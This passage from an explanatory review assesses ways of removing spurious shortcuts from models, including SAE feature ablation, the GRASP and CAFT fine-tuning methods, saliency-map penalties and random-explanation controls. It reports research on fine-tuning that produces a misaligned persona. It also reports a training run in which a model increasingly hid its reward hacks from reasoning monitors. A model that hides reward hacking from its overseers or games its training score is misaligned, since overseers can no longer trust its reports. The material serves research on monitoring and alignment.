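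The repair was tested by measuring how well the model distinguished images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature, such as graffiti without a freight car. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). A method that analyzed each class's whole training set reached 0.917. The repair based on a feature that a person had identified from one image therefore achieved about four-fifths of that method's gain, and it worked on other images of the class.

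The person did contribute something here by recognizing graffiti among the features behind the prediction. But the researchers had chosen classes with documented shortcuts and images that showed those shortcuts. The main comparison also lacks a random-feature control, so we can't tell how much ablating another influential feature, such as the one for wheels, would have changed the AUC.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

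A developer can also intervene during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower dataset, to keep the model from learning a spurious cue. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, removes the directions for an unwanted concept from the model's activations throughout this training, so the model can't easily learn to rely on them. The developer must first identify those directions, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which activations vary most.

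*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the concept. In one test, the team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model on examples of insecure code. Earlier researchers had found that such training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to the paper, the examples share a coding task and a spurious feature, a malicious persona, and the model learns both.

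Their method, GRASP, first fine-tunes the model normally and records the change ΔW in each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition breaks this change into parts, each of which responds to one input direction v and writes along one output direction u. GRASP takes the largest part, discards the fine-tuned model and starts again. During the second run, it replaces each gradient matrix g with

g − (uᵀgv) uvᵀ

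For example, if u = v = (1, 0), the correction sets the top-left entry of a two-by-two gradient to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The model keeps what it had already learned along this component, but fine-tuning can add little to it.

The researchers prove that the largest part matches the spurious one under certain assumptions. Let α be the strength of the spurious signal in an average example and μ the overall strength of the shared task signal, spread evenly over r parts. The overlap between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, is then at least

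1 − 2μ/(α√r)

minus a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. If the spurious signal is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 parts, the bound is 1 − 2/25 = 0.92. If the two signals are equally strong and the task has four parts, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing. The method therefore depends on the spurious signal being the dominant one, which a developer can't confirm from the formula alone.

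In the table, misaligned answers are a percentage of coherent answers to general questions. Task performance is the percentage of code completions with a vulnerability, since the model was supposed to learn to write insecure code.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4 | 87.3 |
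| Gradient correction with a labeled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Gradient correction with a labeled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0 | 92.3 |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The CAFT figures come from published results, and the training lengths differ, so small differences mean little. Still, the sparse autoencoder removed less of the misalignment than principal components did, but preserved slightly more task performance.

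Two further tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first, which trained the model on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without lowering performance on the medical task. The second used financial posts from Reddit, 70% of which leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on other political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while GRASP raised it only to 0.397. Both methods made the model worse at the intended task of giving financial advice, where its score fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning.

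Gilligan-Lee and colleagues compared different ways of using the same direction, which helps to separate the effect of the repair method from the effect of the direction chosen. In the medical test, removing the direction from the activations during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned. Removing it only when the model was answering left 0.3% misaligned, but the model refused to answer 65 of 800 questions and did much worse on the medical task.

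These comparisons do not include blocking a different direction. In the medical test, the largest part of the weight change accounted for about 60% of its variance, so blocking it restricts learning far more than blocking a random direction would. Blocking the second-largest part would be a fairer control. The researchers argue that the blocked part must encode the persona because the model could still do the coding task without it. That supports their interpretation, but the repair did not require anyone to interpret or label the direction.

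### Would another autoencoder find the same features?

Because an autoencoder starts from random weights, training with a different random seed can produce different features for the same model. If one autoencoder has a feature for blond hair and another does not, it is unclear whether the feature belongs to the model or only to one way of dividing up its activations.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested this with two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders on the same layer of the same model, changing only the seed. An algorithm then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in another so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall.

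Li ablated each feature and its partner separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. If δ is the first change and δ′ the second, the error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

summed over 500 images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For instance, a partner that changed the output in the same direction but by half as much would have an error of exactly 0.25 and would just pass.

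| Model and layer | Features in the autoencoder | Average number active at once | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 58% |

The passes are unlikely to be due to chance, because no pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners among the trained features. So some features recur, but how many depends heavily on the layer and the autoencoder.

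In DINOv2's layer 6, 208 of the 512 feature pairs whose read and write directions matched strongly still failed, so similar directions were not enough. Two features can add the same direction to the activations but respond to different parts of an image.

Splitting one feature into several doesn't seem to explain most of the failures either. When Li replaced the partner with a weighted combination of all the second autoencoder's features, the number of passes in layer 6 rose only from 304 to 345 out of 2,560.

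Better training may make features more useful for finding and removing a spurious cue. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) constrained each feature so that the direction it reads and the direction it writes have an inner product of 1. This made features from different seeds more similar. It also raised the SAEBench removal score on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma-2-2B it helped only when more than about 110 features were active at once. With fewer active features, ordinary training did slightly better.

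Even given Li's result, subtracting a particular vector from the model's activations measurably changes its output, whichever seed produced the vector. The result casts doubt on the stronger claim that the model itself contains a distinct unit for blond hair or gender and that the autoencoder has discovered it. To support that claim, a researcher would want the feature to reappear with other seeds and have the same effect when ablated.

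A repair can succeed even if individual features differ from one autoencoder to another. SHIFT removes 55 features together, and a group may be more stable than its members. Li cites earlier work which found that the spaces spanned by groups of features recur across random seeds even when single features do not. Two autoencoders could therefore divide the information about gender differently, and people could still remove most of it from either one.

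Li's experiment also involved no classification task or spurious cue, and each autoencoder was trained on only 4,000 images. Researchers could test whether SHIFT depends on the seed by repeating it with autoencoders trained from different seeds and having different people judge each set of features. If the repaired classifiers gave the same answers on the balanced biographies, the repair would not depend on one autoencoder's features, even if no feature appeared in all the autoencoders.

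## Does a corrected explanation mean the model has dropped the shortcut?

A clean saliency map is weak evidence that an explanation penalty has worked, because the penalty trained the network to produce clean maps. The evidence is weaker the more networks end up with clean maps while still relying on the hospital tag.

Suppose that, without a penalty, 90% of sound networks have clean maps and 10% of networks that rely on the tag do. Sound networks are then nine times as likely to have clean maps, so a developer who started out undecided should be 90% confident that a network with a clean map is sound. If a penalty raises these figures to 95% and 80%, sound networks are only about 1.2 times as likely to have clean maps, and the developer should be about 54% confident. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the problem as a case of Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good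 measure once people optimize it directly.

The 80% is invented, and the conclusion depends on the real figure. That figure can be high in principle, because a network can have a gradient of zero at every training image and still respond to the tag. We need experiments that measure the maps and the behavior separately to find out how often something like this happens in trained networks.

### Maps and accuracy on confounded X-rays

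Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, began by assuming that a network with good maps would also do well on new data. They first tested this on simple artificial images containing one or two crosses, which the network had to count. Training images with one cross always had a box in the bottom left corner, and those with two always had a box in the bottom right. The test images reversed this, so a network that relied on the box would get every answer wrong. Networks trained on the labels alone did so, with an AUC of 0.

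The researchers compared ordinary training with five methods that use masks:

- The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.
- GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores.
- Masked training, which shuffles the pixels outside the mask during training and leaves the test images complete.
- Activation difference, which penalizes the network if its internal activity differs between the complete image and a shuffled copy.
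- An adversarial method, which trains a second network to tell the complete and shuffled versions apart from that activity, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

Each map's score was the overlap between the mask and an equal number of the map's top pixels, calculated as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. If half of those top pixels lie inside the mask, the score is 0.33.

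On the crosses, overlap and AUC rose together across the trained networks, as the assumption predicts. The exception was masked training, which produced networks that classified the reversed images well but whose average map still marked the box. A developer who judged this repair by its maps would have rejected a network that worked. The maps may still have been accurate. These networks had learned to count crosses without learning to ignore a box, and a filter that detects the edges of a cross may also respond to a box, so the box could affect the score without determining the answer.

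The medical tests used two confounded sets of chest X-rays. The first task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training data came from one of two imaging centers. The second was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had X-rays taken from one direction, either front to back or back to front. Both test sets reversed the correlation. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes that marked the signs of disease. For enlarged hearts, the researchers used a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where they had seen differences between the centers.

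The table shows test AUC and the overlap between input gradients and masks, averaged over ten networks. The last row is for networks trained and tested on data without the correlation.

| Training | Site, AUC | Site, overlap | View, AUC | View, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
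| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Labels only, no confounding | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

On the view data, activation difference raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask gave the best overlap but left the network performing at about chance level. Viviano and colleagues found no relationship between overlap and AUC on either medical dataset, and came to doubt the use of saliency maps for diagnosing this kind of failure.

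The last row shows this more clearly. On the site data, maps from GradMask and activation difference agreed with the mask more (0.57 and 0.62) than maps from unconfounded networks, which had never had the shortcut available (0.48), but the AUC of the corrected networks was still about 0.2 lower. On the view data, GradMask matched the unconfounded networks' overlap of 0.17 but did no better than chance. The unconfounded networks were tested on a different mix of images, but a network that ignored the site or the view should do about equally well on both mixes.

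The same row shows that even a network without the shortcut had an overlap of only 0.17 on the pneumonia images, compared with 0.10 for one that had learned it. This is a weakness of the study, because a measure that differs so little between a sound network and a faulty one can hardly track how well a repair worked. The missing relationship on that dataset may therefore reflect the maps or the small boxes more than the repairs. The site data have less of this problem, but there the gains in AUC were small and varied a lot between networks.

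This is probably partly because the masks didn't separate the shortcut from the task. A different center or view changes the whole X-ray, including the heart and lungs. Zech and colleagues had found that most regions of an X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital. A network can therefore use only the area inside the mask and still rely on the shortcut, and its map will look correct and may even be faithful.

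*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (2024) reports a similar gap in text classifiers. Explanation penalties generally did not make the models rely on the words that people had marked, unless the researchers also forced the explanation loss to reach a set bound. Accuracy on data from other sources sometimes improved, but greater agreement with the human annotations didn't predict the improvement. When the researchers forced the models to rely more on the marked words, accuracy on data from other sources fell.

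### Four measures on the same classifiers

Viviano and colleagues used real X-rays, so they could not control what the masks contained. Dembinsky and colleagues had that control because they built their own images, pasting items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a public set of small pictures in ten classes, onto ordinary photographs. They trained networks to name the item and planted one of three shortcuts: a colored square in the upper left corner, a kind of background that went with each class, or a color cast over the whole image. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the shifted test set it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes.

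They trained a convolutional network from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They used the item's outline as the mask. They then tried the four *VISFIS* objectives separately and together. Two of these, sufficiency and uncertainty, change the training images. The other two, invariance and alignment, here constrain the gradient map.

For each network they measured four things:

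- accuracy on the shifted test set;
- reliance, which is accuracy on images showing only the item minus accuracy on images showing only the cue;
- plausibility, the share of a map's total importance that falls on the item;
- fidelity, a test of whether the pixels a map ranks highest really matter most to the prediction.

The fidelity test erases pixels in steps, once from the highest-ranked down and once from the lowest-ranked up. Let Mᵢ be 1 if the prediction is still the same after i steps of the first kind and 0 if it has changed, and let Lᵢ be the same for the second kind. The score is

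Σᵢ (Lᵢ − Mᵢ) · ((n − i + 1)/n)³

A good map scores high because erasing its highest-ranked pixels changes the prediction early, while erasing its lowest-ranked pixels leaves the prediction unchanged for many steps. The cubed factor gives the early steps the most weight. With 20 steps, the first has a weight of 1 and the tenth about 0.17.

The objectives that constrain the map raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on shifted data by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but raised plausibility less. Even a weak penalty changed the maps, and strengthening it changed them little further. The maps were therefore easy to correct, and a corrected map was weak evidence of how much the model's behavior had changed. The transformer showed the same pattern, though it was more robust to begin with and had less room to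 improve.

The researchers also made maps with methods that the training had not used. Maps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are closely related to the penalized gradient, improved along with it. LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records the change in output, showed smaller and less consistent improvements. If the networks had moved their reliance to the clothing, all six methods should have shown it. A developer who has penalized gradients can therefore learn something from a different kind of method, though this is still a comparison of explanations.

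The effect on the model's behavior depended on the type of shortcut. Sufficiency worked best on the colored square and on strongly correlated backgrounds, because showing the item alone removes both. It helped less with the color cast, which also tints the item. A network that recognizes a shirt by its tint can have a map that lies entirely on the shirt, which is a controlled version of the X-ray problem.

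The accuracy gains are probably overstated. The paper's main text describes choosing each objective's strength from five values by accuracy on the shifted test set, the same images used for the reported result (an appendix mentions the validation set instead). If an objective did nothing and its five results differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best would still beat their average by about 1.2 points, which is most of the 1.6 points credited to penalties on the map. We don't know the actual spread, so the bias could be smaller. Because it affects every objective, sufficiency's lead is more trustworthy than the size of any one gain.

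Viviano and colleagues showed how much access to validation data with the correlation reversed can matter. They had used such data to tune their methods. In another test, the validation data had the same correlation as the training data, so they could not tune the penalties and set them all to a strength of 1. On the site data, masked training and GradMask still helped, with test AUCs of 0.78 and 0.74, compared with 0.64 for training on labels only. On the view data, only masked training, at 0.43, did better than training on labels only, at 0.37. Activation difference fell to 0.33, and GradMask had a test AUC of 0.37 despite a validation AUC of 0.92.

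The reliance measure has a subtler problem, because its item-only images are made in the same way as the training images for sufficiency, by keeping the item and replacing everything else with the average background. Sufficiency therefore partly trains for higher accuracy on these images, just as a gradient penalty trains for a cleaner map. Uncertainty trains on images with the item covered, which resemble the cue-only images. This may be why the combined objective often greatly lowered accuracy on cue-only images without giving the best accuracy on the shifted test set. The main evidence that sufficiency changed the model's behavior is accuracy on that test set, which resembles the sufficiency training images less closely.

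Fidelity did not rise when behavior or plausibility improved. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, the sufficiency objective improved both shifted accuracy and reliance, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods. With colored squares that matched the class equally often, the combined objective improved the other three measures, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the explanation maps toward the clothing more than it shifted the network toward using the clothing.

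That may be right for the combined objective, but sufficiency doesn't train the maps. The score may also depend on how concentrated the evidence is. A network that relies on a small square changes its answer as soon as the square disappears, so any map that marks the square scores well. A network that recognizes a coat from its overall shape may keep its answer until much of the coat is gone, which would lower the score even for a perfect map. In either case, a faulty network can have highly faithful maps, so the score shouldn't be used to judge whether a repair succeeded.

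### Training pressure on written reasoning

Something similar can happen when the explanation is text. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which is earning a high training score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run in which the model's written reasoning could affect its score.

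During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

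In a comparable run where the scoring could not draw on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is the best evidence that the change came from pressure on the reasoning rather than some other effect of longer training. But the run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may be different in production models.

The comparison between feature attributions and written reasoning is limited because they are produced differently. An attribution is a calculation that someone else performs on the network. After a gradient penalty, the gradient is still the true slope of the output at that image, but a small slope no longer implies that the model relies little on the feature. Written reasoning has no such fixed relation to the computation. The model produces it word by word, and can leave out the hack or describe a different method.

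The reasoning text is also part of how the model reaches its answer, because each new word depends on the words before it, whereas a saliency map has no effect on the prediction it explains. Penalizing the reasoning might therefore change what the model does, if it can't carry out a complicated hack without writing it down. In Google's run, though, the model evidently could carry out many of its hacks without mentioning them.

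### Checks that don't use the trained explanation

Google could detect the unmentioned hacks because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. The equivalent for a classifier is to examine its predictions on inputs where the cue points to the wrong label.

A shifted test set does this for many images at once, and comparing accuracy on it with accuracy on an ordinary test set gives a rough estimate of how much the network still relies on the shortcut. Suppose a network follows the colored square on 30% of images and recognizes the clothing correctly on 90% of the others. When the square matches the class 95% of the time, accuracy is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 91.5%. When the square is random and matches 10% of the time, accuracy is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 66%. Dividing the gap of 25.5 points by 0.95 − 0.10 gives back the 30%. Real networks combine evidence less neatly, so this is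 only an estimate. Reversing the correlation makes reliance even easier to see. On the view data, the AUC was 0.20, which means the network usually ranked healthy patients above sick ones.

This check covers only the correlations that differ between the two test sets. Viviano and colleagues recommend drawing the validation data from another environment, where many background conditions are likely to differ, so that developers don't have to know the exact cause of the problem. Developers also need a separate shifted set for the final test, or they will repeat the selection problem from the clothing experiment.

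Cue-only inputs test whether the spurious feature is enough by itself to produce the prediction. If a network names the class associated with a colored square for 60% of images that contain nothing else, when guessing would give 10%, it clearly still uses the shortcut. A result near 10% is less conclusive, because an almost empty image is unlike anything in ordinary training, and the network may respond to the square only when there is also an object. Cutting a shirt out of a photograph also leaves a shirt-shaped hole, which could still reveal the item, so Dembinsky and colleagues covered the item with a circle when they hid it for the uncertainty objective.

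Removing or swapping the cue is the most direct of these checks because it leaves the rest of the image the same. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between two X-rays, and also swapped random patches of the same size to rule out a general reaction to editing. The method can also show that a repair is only partial. When Heo and colleagues painted over the colored patches in skin images, even their better repaired networks lost accuracy on those images, by 17 points in one case and 37 in another. The edit should remove the cue completely, since a slight change can miss a response that appears only at cue values between those used in training.

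Some cues, such as the direction from which an X-ray was taken, are hard to edit. To change the direction, a developer would need a second X-ray of the same patient or an image generator that changes the view. A generator may also alter other things, as Sixt and colleagues found when their counterfactuals slightly changed the background. If the prediction then changes, the model relies on something that the edit altered, but not necessarily on the cue.

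## Did the explanation cause the improvement?

A repaired classifier can do better on shifted data for reasons unrelated to the explanation used in the repair. The extra loss term may have reduced overfitting, or the masks may have supplied information that would have helped in any form. Comparisons such as random-explanation controls can separate these causes. In the best-known one, researchers replaced the human annotations with random numbers and still got almost all of the improvement.

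### Training on the wrong regions

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph. Models often learn which answers are common for each kind of question and make little use of the photograph. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut because its answer frequencies differ between the training and test data. For yes/no questions, the more common answer is "no" in the training data and "yes" in the test data.

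Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this test by training models to rely on regions that people considered important. Both use gradients to measure how sensitive an answer is to each region. HINT penalizes the model if its ranking of regions by sensitivity differs from the human ranking. SCR penalizes the model if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does. It also penalizes the model if the region that most affects the correct answer affects a wrong answer even more.

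Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with the wrong regions. In the irrelevant version, they replaced each region's human importance score s with 1 − s. In the random version, they drew the scores uniformly between 0 and 1. They also tried a loss that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers, correct or not, toward zero. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs. "Other" questions have answers that are not yes, no or a number.

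| Fine-tuning | Training data | Shifted test | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 |
| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 |
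| SCR, random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 |
| All answers toward zero | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 |

Drawing new random scores in every pass through the data gave 48.1% for HINT and 49.2% for SCR, so the results didn't depend on using the same wrong regions each time. The loss without regions did about as well using only 1% of the training examples.

Almost all of the improvement came from yes/no questions. With SCR, human regions scored 2.9 points higher than random ones on the "other" questions, which doesn't show in the overall figures. But a model trained with the loss without regions scored 47.8% on those questions, so the advantage came mostly from random regions lowering accuracy.

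### Forgetting which answers are common

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked as regularization, meaning that they kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. In their account, the extra loss weakened the model's learned tendency to answer "no", the usual answer in training, which helped on a test where "yes" was more common.

They point to the drop in training accuracy, from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 78.0%. They also found that human regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3% on VQAv2, where answer frequencies are the same in training and test. Both drops fit their account, but they would also occur if a model had learned to use the photograph and given up a shortcut that still worked on that data. The results with random regions are much better evidence, because a model can't learn from random scores which parts of the photograph matter.

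The researchers also counted how often two models were both right or both wrong on a question. A HINT model trained on human regions and one trained on random regions matched on about 91% of questions, compared with 84% between the human-region model and the original model. This suggests that human and random regions improved the model in similar ways. However, two HINT models trained on different kinds of random scores matched on 97%, so the human regions did affect which questions the model got right, though not how many.

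The loss without regions shows how forgetting could work. It adds a second term to the usual one:

L = BCE(p, y) + λ · BCE(p, 0)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, p is the probability the model gives an answer, and y is the correct score. The second term pushes down an answer's raw score, before conversion to a probability, in proportion to p. At first, it therefore pushes an answer with a probability of 0.9 down nine times as hard as one with a probability of 0.1, so the model's habitual answer loses its lead.

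"No" would regain its lead over "yes" if training continued until the loss was as low as possible. An answer that is correct with frequency q would then score q/(1 + λ), so with λ = 1, frequencies of 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes" would give scores of 0.35 and 0.15. The benefit must therefore depend on the details of a short fine-tuning run, which the researchers did not trace.

The experiment also doesn't show that relying on the right regions is useless, because the methods barely got the models to do so. Even with human regions, the region that most affected a correct answer was outside the three most relevant ones in 70% of cases for HINT and 80% for SCR. Shrestha and colleagues still consider the goal worthwhile, but want researchers to check that gains have the intended cause.

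### Did the models have a fair chance?

These models usually receive a photograph as a list of objects found by a detector. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a horse, training a model to rely on that object when the answer is "cow" teaches it to associate "horse" in the input with the answer "cow". *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) found that only 30% of its training questions had all the relevant objects correctly represented in the input. The questions came from GQA, a dataset that links questions to labeled objects in photographs.

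They added the missing objects to the training inputs, retrained the models, and tested them on shifted questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. HINT went from 1.1 points below a model without it to 1.6 points above. SCR's gain grew from 0.2 to 1.8 points, and that of *VISFIS*, Ying and colleagues' combination of four objectives, grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points. Each comparison was with a model trained on the same inputs, so the added objects alone don't explain the larger gains.

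The quality of the marks mattered too. Reich and Schultz usually checked both the location and the identity of an object before marking it as relevant. When they checked only the location, as earlier studies had done, the marks included many irrelevant neighboring objects, and *VISFIS* gained 3.9 points instead of 6.3. This is a milder version of the test with irrelevant regions, but the errors did reduce the gain. The main comparison has no random marks, so some of the remaining 3.9 points could still come from regularization. On another dataset, VQA-HAT, correcting the inputs and marks brought no consistent benefit.

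The test in the original experiment was also poorly suited to measuring whether a model relies on the right regions. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) sorts answers on VQA-CPv2 by whether they were correct and whether the model relied on the relevant objects. The model that Shrestha and colleagues had used answered 14% of the questions correctly while relying on those objects and 36% correctly without relying on them. A higher score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model relies more on the right regions, however it was trained.

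The researchers built a stricter test by replacing an object in the model's input, such as a cat with a dog, and changing the correct answer to match. On this test, the model answered only 4% of questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects. Its overall accuracy was 16%, and it rose to 64% when they filled in missing objects during training. This fix corrected the inputs and did not penalize any explanation.

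### Gains that disappear with random masks

Ying and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments partly in response to the finding about random regions. They trained *VISFIS* with human masks and again with random ones. They also included a baseline that removes random parts of the input during training, which regularizes the model without human masks. The table shows percent accuracy on shifted data for three datasets, including CLEVR-XAI, which has computer-generated scenes and exact masks.

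| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random parts removed | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT's loss | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR's loss | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| *VISFIS*, human masks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| *VISFIS*, random masks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

With random masks, *VISFIS* did worse than training on labels alone, so its gains can't be a general effect of the added losses. HINT's and SCR's losses did not clearly beat the baselines. For VQA-HAT, the researchers counted only the "other" questions, leaving out the yes/no questions that had produced most of the earlier gains.

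The 10.5-point gap between human and random masks on CLEVR-XAI overstates the value of the human masks, because one of the *VISFIS* objectives trains the model to answer from the marked parts alone. Randomly marked parts often lack the object the question is about, so the model has to learn to guess. The 4.7-point gain over removing random parts is a fairer estimate.

Results for separate objectives help divide up the improvement on CLEVR-XAI. Accuracy was 36.8% with labels only, 39.1% when training removed random parts, and 40.9% when it removed the parts that people had marked irrelevant. The full method reached 43.8%. About 2.3 of the 7 points required no masks, and another 1.8 required masks but no explanation of the model. The last 2.9 points came from adding three objectives, two of which constrain the explanation. Most of the published 95% intervals on this dataset extend about one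 point either side, so the smaller steps are uncertain.

### Plausible explanations and correct answers

If the masks improved the models by correcting their reasons, more accurate models should have more plausible explanations. Ying and colleagues found only a weak correlation across models between accuracy and average plausibility (0.14, with an interval of ±0.19). On CLEVR-XAI, the *VISFIS* models were 7 points more accurate on shifted data than models trained on labels alone, but their explanations agreed less with the human masks (a plausibility score of 22.7, compared with 28.8).

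The researchers then grouped 4 million individual predictions by how faithful the explanation was. They measured faithfulness by keeping or removing the features that the explanation ranked highest and recording how much the model's confidence changed. Among the most faithful explanations, the model was right about 90% of the time when the explanation was as plausible as possible and about 12.5% of the time when it was as implausible as possible. Among the least faithful, plausibility was almost unrelated to accuracy.

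This fits the view that models answer correctly when they use the relevant objects, but the researchers acknowledge that it is a correlation. A question about one large, obvious object may be easy both to answer and to explain, which would produce the same pattern without any training on masks.

Ying and colleagues also tested whether measures of good reasoning on ordinary data predict accuracy on shifted data. The measures corresponded to three of the training objectives: sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty. Across the models trained on CLEVR-XAI, accuracy on ordinary data alone had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the three measures did not improve the prediction, giving a correlation of 0.852 on models held out from the fit. Adding the model's average confidence instead raised the correlation to 0.907, so a better predictor was possible.

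### Random words in written explanations

Random explanations have also done worse than real ones in text classification. Murty, Koh and Liang (2020), in *ExpBERT*, trained classifiers to decide how two names in a sentence are related, such as whether two people are married. The researchers wrote general explanations of the labels, for instance that married couples go on honeymoons. A pretrained language model compared each sentence with each explanation and produced a list of numbers that the classifier used as extra features.

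For the control, the researchers replaced words in the explanations with random words and kept the number of explanations the same. The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of detected relations that are correct with the share of true relations that are detected.

| Explanations | Married couples | Chemicals that cause diseases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9 | 49.7 |
| Random words | 56.4 | 49.6 |
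| Real | 63.5 | 52.4 |
| Real plus ten random ones | 62.4 | 51.8 |

On the first task, random words produced a third of the gain, perhaps because they gave the classifier more features to work with. The other two-thirds depended on the explanations' content. On the second task, random words didn't help at all. These explanations describe the task and not the classifier, so the experiment shows that human knowledge improved the model, but it doesn't test any method of explaining a model's behavior.

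In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate conversations. Adding written explanations to the ratings lowered the test loss in all 18 combinations of dataset and rating scale. Adding some kinds of random word sequences also worked better than using ratings alone, which the researchers interpret as regularization. But random text can also retain some of the original information.

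But the sequences that helped had words in common with the real explanations. An explanation of a low rating might contain words such as "repetitive" and "unnatural", which can reveal the rating whatever order they appear in. A stricter control would use an explanation from a conversation with a different rating, which would keep the text fluent but break its connection to the label.

### Highlighting words or labeling more examples

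The time people spend on explanations could go into labeling more data instead. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared these two uses of time, starting with 1,000 labeled sentences from movie reviews. Crowd workers took an average of 141 seconds to label a sentence as positive or negative, and 110 seconds to highlight the words that supported a given label. From these times, the researchers calculated that in 24 hours a worker could label 615 new sentences or highlight words in 783 existing ones.

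Researchers trained models to give weight to the highlighted words and tested them on reviews from other sources. On average, 30 minutes of highlighting helped about as much as 24 hours of labeling. With 48 hours, labeling new sentences was better.

The apparent advantage of highlighting depends on the slow labeling speed. If a worker needed only 20 seconds to judge a short sentence, 24 hours would yield 4,320 labels instead of 615. The benefit of brief annotation is also hard to distinguish from chance, since 30 minutes of highlighting covers only 16 of the 1,000 sentences. In one test, a model had to classify both a review and edited versions of it correctly. It succeeded on 71.8% of reviews without extra annotation and 68.2% after ten minutes of labeling, which covers only four sentences. The standard deviations across three runs were 6.8 and 10.2 points.

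The 48-hour comparison has a different problem. Highlighting all 1,000 sentences would take about 31 hours, leaving nothing to highlight in the remaining 17. The published figures for 24 and 48 hours of highlighting are identical on the test with edited reviews.

A list of emotional words may replace either kind of annotation with less work. Joshi and colleagues used published lists to mark relevant words automatically across the full training set. One of their training methods reached 95.8% accuracy on long movie reviews with the lists, 95.5% with human highlights, and 89.8% with neither. At least on this task, most of the benefit did not require people to explain individual examples.

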